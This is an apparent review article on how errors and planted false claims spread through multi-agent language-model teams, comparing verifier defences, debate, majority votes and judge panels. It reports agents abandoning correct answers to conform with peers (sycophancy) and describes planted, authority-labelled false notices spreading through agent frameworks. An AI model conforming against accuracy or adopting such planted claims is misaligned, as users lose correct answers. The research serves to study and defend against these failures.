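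The checks achieved almost nothing unless the software could also block messages. When Xie and colleagues left the checks running but turned off blocking, only 3% of results were clean, compared with 2% with no defence. The checks still used about 35,000 tokens per run.

In the epidemic model, the defence mainly makes the claim less contagious. In LangGraph, the fitted β fell from 0.42 with no defence to 0.07 under Speed and 0.04 under Strict, and final coverage fell from 80% to 18% and 4%. The fitted recovery rate fell to zero, so by the model's test the claim was still growing in the protected teams, though very slowly. A longer job might give it time to spread.

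The verifier also needs facts to check claims against, and in these tests it could consult a collection that the researchers had assembled. The claim about 93 names on a mailing list would have matched nothing in that collection, so the verifier would probably have marked it yellow and passed it on labelled "unverified". That could still have helped, because the label would have appeared in the agents' notes. A deceiver who alone holds the relevant evidence would be harder to deal with, since no other source could contradict the lie. Xie and colleagues also did not test attackers who watch the defence and adapt to it.

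### Errors that shrink along a chain

Models make most errors in working systems by accident, and the next agent may well be able to correct them. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed such errors through 500 short chains, half with two agents and half with three. The agents answered questions on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent after the first received the question and all the earlier answers, and wrote an improved version.

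The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a language model as judge. Their amplification factor is the last agent's average score divided by the first agent's, so a value below 1 means errors shrank. The factor was 0.84 for chains of two agents and 0.64 for chains of three, where the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27.

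Jamshidi and colleagues also matched the claims in each answer to the claims in the next agent's answer. The next agent corrected or weakened the claim in 55% of cases and made it worse in 7%. In 15%, it deleted the claim or "corrected" one that was already right. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 78.9% to 76.9%, even as the hallucination score improved. An agent can reduce unsupported statements by cutting material, but some of what it cuts will be true.

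However, the chain may account for less of the improvement than it seems to. The study used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, and the published averages imply that they always worked in that order. LLaMA's average score over the whole experiment matches that of the third agents to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's matches that of the first agents. If LLaMA makes fewer unsupported statements than the other models, it would lower the score from third place even if the earlier answers didn't help it. Revision itself probably helps, since the score was 0.37 when one model revised its own answer, against 0.42 for a single unrevised answer. But the 500 runs can't separate the benefit of a longer chain from the benefit of ending with LLaMA.

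The results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues. The agents in these chains had the job of improving the answer, and an agent that has learned about photosynthesis can recognise a mistake about it, whereas one reading that a company has moved its database has nothing to check the claim against.

A longer chain also gives agents more chances to drop a falsehood, but more chances to lose a fact. Suppose each agent speaks once, reads only its predecessor and repeats a planted claim 92% of the time. The claim then has a 72% chance (0.92⁴) of surviving four handoffs and a 43% chance of surviving ten. In many real pipelines, however, later agents can read everything that came before, which gives the planted claim several chances to reach each of them.

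### Predicting where a workflow is fragile

The epidemic model uses one adoption rate for the whole team, although a careful agent and a careless one respond differently to the same message. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure each agent separately and use the results to predict how the whole team will react to an error. Their method is called REPA, for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents, and works as follows:

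1. Run the team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted at a known point.
2. Have a language model score how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs. It scores four kinds of change: factual errors, unsupported statements, departures from the source, and irrelevance.
3. From many such pairs, estimate how strongly upstream changes alter what each agent reads, and how strongly the agent's output reacts.
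4. Combine these estimates along every route that a message can take to the final answer.

For example, suppose a researcher agent carries 80% of an error in its source into its notes, and a writer agent carries half of any error in the notes into the report. The predicted error in the report is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40% of the original. If the writer also reads the source directly and reproduces 30% of its error, the prediction rises to 70%. REPA does the same arithmetic with tables of numbers instead of single percentages, because one kind of error can turn into another as it passes between agents.

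Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows and three Qwen models with 9 to 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA's ranking of the test conditions, from least to most affected, had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. A direct method, which estimated the inserted error's effect on the final answer while ignoring the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.58. REPA was only slightly better than the direct method at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 or 0.26.

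So the method is more useful for comparing how fragile different arrangements are than for forecasting how much damage an error will do. Any mistakes in the scoring also affect its predictions. In a separate check, the scoring model agreed fairly well with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 about factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but less well about unsupported statements (0.60). Yu and colleagues caution that this check doesn't validate the earlier scores used to make the predictions.

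When every agent that read the shared task material received the same error, the teams' accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points to a shared error.

REPA can also trace a fault to its source. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and then tried to identify that agent. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was right 43% of the time, because a downstream agent's output can change more than the faulty agent's. REPA subtracts the change that each agent received from other agents, and it was right 77% of the time. In a related test, restoring the original instructions of only the agent that REPA selected raised the team's accuracy from 17% to 31%, compared with 32% for the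 undamaged team.

The same approach can help decide which agent should get retrieved documents. When the researchers gave documents only to the agent that REPA selected, accuracy rose by an average of 19 points over no retrieval, and token use rose by 16%. Giving documents to every agent used many more tokens. It was clearly more accurate than giving them to the selected agent alone with the 14-billion-parameter model, but not with the largest model.

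### How much the shape of the network matters

A team's designer can choose whose output each agent reads, so it would be useful to know whether some arrangements limit the spread of errors better than others. The best-known figures come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compares single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. They report that errors are amplified 17.2 times in teams of independent agents, 7.8 times in teams whose members debate, and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator.

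The factor of 17.2 estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' working logs. It does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. The revised version of the paper, which covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, calls it a "trace-level" factor and puts teams' task failure rate at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. On average, single agents completed 46.6% of tasks, independent teams 37.0% and centralised teams 46.3%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

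The figure of 17.2 can't measure errors spreading from agent to agent either, because the independent agents never exchange messages. The software joins their answers together without comparing them. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the paper's count of coordination failures, which is zero for independent teams. When Kim and colleagues included the amplification factor in a statistical model of success, it had no significant effect of its own. Their finding that checking helps is better supported. In teams where a coordinator or other agents examined the answers, the factual error rate was 22.7% lower than for a single agent, while in independent teams it was 4.6% higher.

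Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached a very different conclusion with eight small open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. He told a model that it had already assigned a certain probability to a claim, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, then showed it a colleague's probability and recorded its revised one. From 73,080 of these measurements, he fitted a rule for how each model updates its probability. He ran real groups of 12 agents, connected as a ring, a star, a complete network or a mostly local network with a few shortcuts, and used the fitted rules to simulate groups of 10,000.

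In the real groups, changing the network moved the final average belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In the simulations, the network's connectivity explained practically none of the variation in the final average.

The classical theory of opinion networks assumes that people move towards the average of what they hear, so it matters who hears whom. The eight AI models often violated this assumption. In 5% to 24% of exchanges with clear disagreement, depending on the model, the agent moved away from its colleague's view. Some models also drifted in one direction regardless of what other agents told them. If each round raises the group's average belief by 0.02, a group that starts at 0.30 reaches 0.90 after 30 rounds, however its members are connected. For four of the eight models, simulated groups ended up believing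 the false claims.

Dhayalkar recommends testing a model in pairs, to see how its belief in known falsehoods drifts, before using it in a group. The test is helpful but not sufficient, because groups of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B came to believe false claims even though the models' belief in such claims fell slightly on average across all pairs.

The studies disagree about shape partly because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured extra work and completed tasks, while Dhayalkar measured where a group's belief ended up. Xie and colleagues' result on that question was similar to Dhayalkar's, since the outdated notice reached all or nearly all of the agents in every framework. Shape mostly affected how the notice spread. It moved step by step along chains, while in stars it reached everyone at once after the central agent had accepted it.

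The tasks differ too. Dhayalkar's agents discussed a single yes-or-no claim, and none of them divided up the work or wrote the final answer. In Kim and colleagues' tasks, a coordinator could do both, and whether that helped depended on the task. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where separate agents could study separate documents, but 50% worse at a planning game in which each step depended on the one before.

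The choice of models may matter as well. Strong drift can outweigh any effect of the network, and the two smallest models in Dhayalkar's study moved towards belief by almost the same amount whether a claim was true or false. He warns that the findings may not apply to much larger models. Kim and colleagues used larger commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but didn't measure drift, so these two studies don't show how much of the difference comes from the models.

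The shape of a team matters most when an error enters at a single point. Dhayalkar spread the initial opinions across the whole group, so his design had no such point. Xie and colleagues planted the same notice with either the central agent of a star or one of its workers. It reached every agent in both frameworks they tested when they planted it with the central agent. When they planted it with a worker, the adoption rate was only 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph, because the central agent usually didn't pass it on. An error at the centre is much like the shared errors that Yu and colleagues inserted, since every agent reads it. Designers who can't check everything should therefore probably check central agents and shared documents first.

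Wording had a large effect in both studies that varied it. In Dhayalkar's simulations, changing only the phrasing of messages from assertive to hedged raised the final average for one model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.30 to 0.61. The authority labels that Xie and colleagues added had an even larger effect on whether a false claim survived. The framework also mattered. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star network, but claims with these labels reached the finished work in about 42% of runs in CrewAI and more than 99% in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from each framework's rules for passing on messages.

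## Debate between AI models compared with a simple vote

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. People who set up debates hope that one model's argument will expose another's error, but the messages can also spread errors. A majority vote instead takes the most common answer among models that have not communicated. It requires less computation than debate, and several recent studies have found that it often does better.

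### How a debate runs

In the version that Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested, a debate has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Software shows each agent the other agents' answers, its own previous answer and the question. It asks the agent to use these opinions "carefully as additional advice" and give a revised answer.
3. All the agents revise at the same time, and step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
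4. The software takes the most common final answer.

A debate ends with a vote, so comparing five debaters with one agent can't show whether the discussion helped. Any improvement might come entirely from voting on five answers. A fairer test compares the debate's final answer with a vote on the answers from step 1, which the agents produce anyway.

Yilun Du and colleagues popularized the procedure in 2023 with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They reported gains on reasoning tasks such as arithmetic, including over a majority vote. Other researchers then gave the debaters different personas, limited whose answers each one could read, or added a judge. The word "debate" also has an older meaning in AI safety. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, trace it to a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems, in which a structured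 argument helps a judge find hidden contradictions. The debates in this section are instead meant to get a better answer from the group.

### Five agents on seven tests

Choi and colleagues gave seven sets of 100 to 300 questions to five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when every debater could read all the others' responses.

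| Test | One agent | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81 | 76 | 67 | 99 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87 | 89 | 83 | 94 |
| Professional medicine | 79 | 81 | 81 | 79 |
| Formal logic | 49 | 56 | 48 | 54 |
| Completing a passage | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Common sense | 82 | 86 | 84 | 83 |
| Picking the better chatbot reply | 48 | 50 | 51 | 49 |
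| Average | 72 | 74 | 71 | 77 |

On average, the vote beat two rounds of debate by three percentage points and five rounds by six, but its lead came entirely from the two mathematical tests. On the other five, two rounds of debate matched the vote or beat it by up to three points, although with so few questions, differences that small could be due to chance. The vote led on more tests with another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, winning five of the seven and averaging 72%, compared with 69% for two rounds of debate and 62% for one agent.

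Voting probably suits mathematical questions because there are many ways to get a sum wrong. Agents working separately seldom arrive at the same wrong number, so the right answer can win with only two votes out of five.

Debate's early reputation may be partly due to how software extracted the agents' final answers. If the software can't find the answer at the end of an agent's reasoning, it marks a correct answer as wrong. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their final answer in curly brackets, the vote beat two rounds of debate on GSM8K by 94% to 89%. Debate won by 75% to 67% when they instead used the extraction method of Du and colleagues. This is one test with one model, but it shows that the extraction method can reverse the result.

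### Why counting answers does not improve them

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model of an agent. The agent holds a weight for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. It gives each answer with a probability equal to its belief in that answer. Whenever it reads an answer, including its own from the previous round, it adds one to that answer's weight.

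Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is 3/5, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. Every agent then reads all five answers:

- On average, 5 × 0.6 = 3 of the answers are right and 2 are wrong.
- Adding these to the agent's weights turns (3, 2) into (6, 4).
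- The agent's belief in the right answer is now 6/10, which is still 0.6.

The number of right answers may differ in a particular debate. If four answers are right, the agent's belief rises to 0.7, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. But all the possible rises and falls cancel exactly when weighted by their probabilities.

The same argument works for any numbers. Let *S* be the total weight, *p* the belief in the right answer and *n* the number of answers the agent reads. The right answer starts with a weight of *pS* and gains *pn* on average, so the expected new belief is (*pS* + *pn*) / (*S* + *n*), which equals *p*. All five agents have read the same answers, so they still share one belief and the calculation applies again in the next round. The belief can rise or fall, but its expected next value is always its current value. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. A gambler's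 money in a fair game is another example.

The theorem is about one agent's belief, but a debate ends with a vote. Before any discussion, a vote among these five agents is right about 68% of the time, like the vote of the five independent voters described earlier. After one round of discussion, the agents share either a raised or a lowered belief, so they are more often right together or wrong together. Working through all six possible counts shows that the vote's accuracy falls to about 67%, even though each agent had to write a second answer.

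*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this loss. When the answers of *N* agents have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent answers. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth fewer than two independent ones.

When a question has more than two options, the right answer can win a vote without a majority. If agents answer independently, choosing the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always select the right one. Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the vote's accuracy, but in this example it applies only to groups of more than 100 agents. For a panel of five, the evidence for voting on such questions comes mainly from experiments.

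### What the martingale theorem assumes

The theorem's most important assumption is that agents only count answers and don't weigh the reasoning behind them. In the mathematical model, a wrong answer with no explanation adds as much weight as a right answer with a flawless proof. The theorem therefore leaves out the ability to tell good reasoning from bad, which is supposed to make debate work. It shows that debate needs this ability, or something else that favours right answers. Experiments have to show whether models have this ability.

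The theorem also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, counting itself. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when they are connected in a line. Suppose three agents in a line each start with weights of (1, 1), and only the agent at one end answers correctly. After they read their neighbours, their beliefs in the right answer are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The middle agent's belief is 0.40, but the average of the three is 0.38, so its belief is expected to fall slightly in the next round. In other cases, an agent's belief can be expected to rise.

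Using different agents doesn't necessarily help either. If they all read one another and start with the same total weight, individual beliefs can drift, but Choi and colleagues show that the group's average belief is still a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value.

The theorem's prediction fits some of the data. Between the first and fifth rounds of debate, the average accuracy of the individual Qwen agents stayed at 80% in professional medicine and 79% in completing passages, but it fell from 49% to 40% in formal logic. These figures start after the agents had already read one another's answers once, and the biggest change seems to have happened by then. In arithmetic, one agent working alone scored 81%, but the five debaters averaged only 54% after the first exchange, a drop much too large for a theory in which discussion has no effect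 on average.

### Right answers abandoned under pressure

Wynn and colleagues tested whether debate can make a group of models less accurate than a simple vote. They formed ten different teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B, and asked them questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Each team voted on its first answers and again after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. The largest loss was 12 points, for a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents on general knowledge. The largest gain was 5.6 points, also on general knowledge, for the team with one of each model. Accuracy for the team of three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than one point on every test.

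When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when neither of the other two agents shared it. This resembles the conformity in Asch's experiments, but it doesn't prove that the agents were conforming, because an agent that disagrees with two others has a legitimate reason to reconsider its answer. The stronger evidence against the agents is that they would have been right more often overall if they had kept their first answers.

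Wynn and colleagues also told the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. They took the idea from political science, where small payments for correct answers reduce partisan bias in surveys. The instruction did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers agents abandoned, and in many cases the number went up.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much sycophancy between models affects debate. They ran five-round debates between two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and selected those in which the agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right. When two copies of Llama debated common-sense questions, 86% of these debates failed to end with both agents right. With three copies, the figure was 49%. Both figures include debates that ended with the agents still disagreeing,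 so they overstate how often every agent ended up wrong.

Yao and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each agent from 0 to 100 for how far it echoed the others without reasoning of its own. In the common-sense debates, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents changed a right answer to a wrong one. But the score depended on whether an agent had changed its answers to match another agent's, so the two measures overlap and some correlation was inevitable.

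Yao and colleagues tested this more directly by changing how agreeable the agents were. They wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony above accuracy. Teams of peacemakers tended to do worst, but the differences were modest. On common-sense questions, pairs of Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% depending on their instructions, and pairs of one Qwen and one Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%. They recommend mixing troublemakers and peacemakers, although the best Qwen–Llama pair on these questions consisted of two troublemakers. They tried 45 combinations for identical agents and 81 for different ones, so the best results are partly due to luck.

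### Three causes of failure

Sycophancy can't explain every failure. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated sycophancy from other causes using teams of ten identical agents. The agents answered difficult questions and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, they read their teammates' answers and reasoning before each revision. In one control condition, they read solutions to unrelated problems, and in the other, they saw only their own previous answer. Every team ended with a vote. The table gives percentages, and its last three columns cover only the debate condition.

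| Test and model | Correct after debate | Correct after unrelated text | Correct after revising alone | Right answers abandoned | Majority answer adopted | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 59 | 63 | 61 | 7 | 73 | 65 |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 21 | 31 | 48 | 70 | 27 | 53 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 40 | 41 | 11 | 58 | 49 |
| University subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 65 | 67 | 13 | 86 | 74 |
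| University subjects, Ministral-3-8B | 62 | 65 | 65 | 15 | 81 | 81 |
| University subjects, Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 44 | 48 | 21 | 70 | 69 |

Revising alone beat debate in all six rows, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Without this control, debate would sometimes have seemed to improve accuracy greatly. On the mathematical problems, a single Qwen agent answering once got 26% right and the debating team got 59%, but ten agents that revised alone and then voted did at least as well as the debating team.

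In some rows the main problem was conformity. Qwen agents answering university-level questions adopted the previous round's most common answer 86% of the time. Debate raised agreement within the team to 90%, compared with 82% when the agents revised alone, but accuracy was six points lower. On the mathematical problems, Qwen agents that read responses from two other agents followed the majority almost as often as those that read responses from nine.

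Ministral failed at mathematics for a different reason. Its agents abandoned 70% of their right answers after reading the other agents' work and corrected only 11% of their wrong ones. Conformity should have raised agreement within the team, but agreement was lower after debate (42%) than after revising alone (55%). The extra text seems to have confused the agents, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call contextual fragility.

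The last cause is the final vote, which can discard a right answer that an agent still holds. In 53% of the mathematical problems, at least one of the ten Ministral agents had the right answer after the debate, but the team chose it only 21% of the time. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because when ten agents guess at a question with four options, at least one will usually be right, and the team has no way to identify it.

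In these debates, each agent saw only a shortened version of the other agents' reasoning, of at most 140 tokens (about 100 words), with the most confident agent's reasoning first. A fuller argument might have been easier to check, but it would have used more tokens, and the debates already used between two and three and a half times as many as revising alone.

### When debate can beat a vote

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can outperform a majority vote. In Hu and colleagues' model, every answer reflects some underlying idea about the problem, and each agent reads the other agents' answers to work out which idea explains them best. At least one agent must start with an answer that fits the true idea better than any other. The agents' answers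 must also depend only on the underlying ideas, which rules out changing an answer just to agree. Under these and some milder conditions, one agent's good answer can spread to the rest of the group.

The two theorems are compatible because they assume different kinds of agents. Choi and colleagues model agents that count answers, while Hu and colleagues model agents that judge what the answers contain. Yoa and colleagues conclude that software should start a discussion only when it is likely to help. In their system, one agent answers alone, and the software checks how much probability the model gave to the words of its answer. If that probability is low, the software has a second agent challenge the answer. Yoa and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of multi-agent methods, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

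Another way to favour right answers is to give more weight to confident ones. This works if confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Suppose the five agents again start with weights of (3, 2), and confidence makes each right answer count as 1.2 and each wrong one as 0.8. If three of the five answers are right, the weights become (6.6, 3.6), a belief of 0.65 in the right answer. Averaged over every possible number of right answers, the belief rises from 0.60 to 0.64. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that beliefs drift towards the right answer whenever more confident answers are more often right.

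Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained each agent to give its answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to use the other agents' scores when revising. They also made the starting answers more varied by generating ten and selecting five that included as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this selection raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%.

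With both changes, debate beat the majority vote on all eight sets of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. Two of the sets came from subjects the agents had not trained on. This is the clearest evidence here that a modified debate can beat a vote, but the comparison isn't quite even because it doesn't include a vote among the trained models or a vote that counts all ten starting answers. Selecting for variety also discards information about how common each answer was, which a vote uses.

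In Liu and colleagues' version, an agent also adds weight according to its own critique of the arguments, an ability that the martingale theorem leaves out. Suppose that this critique adds 2 units in total. If the agent divided them according to its current belief of 0.6, the right answer would get 1.2 and its belief would not change on average. If its critique is good enough to give the right answer 1.5, the expected weights after one round are (7.5, 4.5) and its belief rises to 0.625. The same advantage adds only about 0.016 in the next round and 0.012 in the one after, because the agent has already accumulated more weight. The agents' answers also become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. Together these effects could explain why debates often peak after a round or two.

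Liu and colleagues tried to improve critique by having a model write several solutions to a mathematical problem, showing it two of them and rewarding it for reaching the correct answer. They report that Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained this way did better in debates on competition mathematics. The models also became better at solving problems alone, which would improve a vote too, so the better debate results don't by themselves show that debate now outperforms voting.

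Choi and colleagues also tried simpler rules that needed no training. Under one, an agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority had to keep it. This brought Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds to 76%, just below the 77% of a plain vote. They also simulated agents that never gave up a right answer, which reached 83% after five rounds. A real system couldn't apply that rule without already knowing the answers, but the result indicates how much accuracy debates lose when agents abandon correct answers.

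Software can also correct the final vote. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. After debating, the agents were split two to one on 39% of the questions, and the lone agent was right in about a quarter of those splits. The researchers trained a small statistical program to decide when to overturn the majority, using 22 features of each debate, including how much support each side's reasoning had received and whether the lone agent had held its position throughout. The program overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 points from the majority vote's 74.3%. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it overturned 164 majorities, 94 of them wrongly, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

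The program by He et al. improves on a vote taken after debate, so its success doesn't show that the debate itself was worthwhile. They also set the program's level of caution separately for each set of questions, using the same questions they reported results on, so the true gain may be smaller than reported.

### Small models and stronger ones

Most of the direct comparisons between debate and voting used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Yao and colleagues used larger models, but they switched off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step thinking and compared debate to a single agent rather than to a vote.

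Choi and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with two stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, debates in which every agent could read every other scored within one point of the vote on both tests. With three copies of GPT-4, three rounds of debate scored within two points of the vote on all four tests, slightly ahead on common sense and slightly behind on the others. Debate therefore seems to do less harm to more capable models, and the steady results for GPT-4o-mini in Wynn and colleagues' experiment also suggest this. However, any benefit from debate is hard to see on easy tests. The GPT-4 vote was already right on 99.7% of the arithmetic questions, so debate had almost nothing to correct.

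Tests of newer models don't always compare debate with a simple vote. Kim and colleagues' comparison of agent teams included debating teams and newer models, but their independent agents did not vote. A model that reasons at length before answering might be much better at judging another model's argument, which would give debate the advantage that Liu and colleagues describe. Such a model might also find most of its own mistakes without help.

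Debate can't be compared with a simple vote on tasks such as writing a report or summary, because no two agents will write the same text. Choi and colleagues had Qwen agents debate summaries of 30 news articles and scored the best agent's summaries by how much of their wording matched a reference version. The scores barely changed over three rounds. That measure can't show whether a summary has become more accurate, so the result is weak evidence about whether debate helps with open-ended work.

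## Panels of different models that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model share its blind spots, so an obvious improvement on the votes described so far is to ask models from different companies. Developers often do this when they use AI to grade AI. A single judge may have quirks, such as favouring the first of two answers it reads, and developers hope that a panel of different models will cancel them out. The main obstacle is that the models' errors are correlated, meaning that different models get the same questions wrong more often than they would by chance.

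### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A woman is playing the violin" implies "A woman is making music" and contradicts "The woman is asleep". A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as the correct one. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

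Kohli then scored each judge 1 for every wrong label and 0 for every right one, and calculated the correlation between any two judges' scores. A correlation of 0 means that two judges are wrong together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same pairs. The average correlation was 0.391.

The formula given earlier for debating agents turns this correlation into an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that the panel is worth. It comes from the variance of an average. If *n* judges err independently and each one's marks have variance *v*, the average of their marks has variance *v*/*n*. If every two judges' marks correlate at ρ, the variance of the average rises to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. A smaller panel of *m* independent judges would have the same variance if

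*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For the nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so their errors cancel out about as well as those of two independent judges. Five of the judges would be equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and no panel with this average correlation could be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges joined it. The formula describes how steady the average vote is, so the panel's accuracy may differ from that of two independent judges.

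All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs (5.1%). If they had erred independently at their measured rates, this would have happened about once in 25,000 pairs. The judges all gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli calculates that if the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would have been wrong.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation of nine judges with the same kinds of error, but with the errors uncorrelated, the vote was right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentences and a test of choosing the better chatbot reply, the real panel did 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points worse than its best member. Kohli also tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating which answers each judge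 tends to confuse. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

The results look somewhat worse than they are because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. At least 80% of the human readers agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, so some of the "errors" are reasonable readings that several judges shared. But on those 179 pairs the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also grouped the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, and this measure of difficulty explained 7% to 14% of the gap. Difficulty probably explains more than that, because sentences that people find easy can still be hard for models.

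### The co-failure ceiling

A vote can't select a right answer that none of the voters gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, derives a measurable limit from this. If β is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong, a method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. The limit applies to votes and to routers, which are programs that choose which model answers each question, but not to methods that write a new answer.

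Developers who want to know whether combining models is worthwhile usually look at the average correlation between pairs of models, as Kohli did. Chen proves that for three or more models this number can't determine β. A small example shows why. Suppose that two teams of three models each answer yes-or-no questions of four equally common kinds:

| Kind of question | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
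| 1 | All three wrong | All three right |
| 2 | Only the first model wrong | Only the first model right |
| 3 | Only the second model wrong | Only the second model right |
| 4 | Only the third model wrong | Only the third model right |

In both teams, each model is wrong half the time, and any two models are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. The average correlation is therefore 0 for both teams, but β is 25% for Team X and 0 for Team Y. The ceiling is also a poor guide to how well a majority vote will do. Team X's majority is right 75% of the time, which matches its ceiling. Team Y's majority is right only 25% of the time, although its ceiling is 100%.

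In large pools of models, estimates based on correlation tend to understate how often all the models fail together. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and on the rest each model errs independently 20% of the time. All the models then fail together on 8.8% of questions with two models, 5.8% with three, and 5.0% with ten or more. The usual estimate assumes that difficulty varies smoothly along a bell-shaped curve, so the predicted rate of joint failure keeps falling towards zero as more models are added.

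Chen gave 330 mathematical problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The average correlation between models predicted 2.1%, and using each pair's own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. Choosing among the models' answers could therefore get at most 94.8% of the problems right, about 11 points more than the best single model. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true rate of shared failure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4 times the prediction. An earlier version of the analysis put this ratio at 32 because it used an unsuitable kind of correlation. Software marked the solutions against an answer key, so any mistake in the key would also count as a failure by every model.

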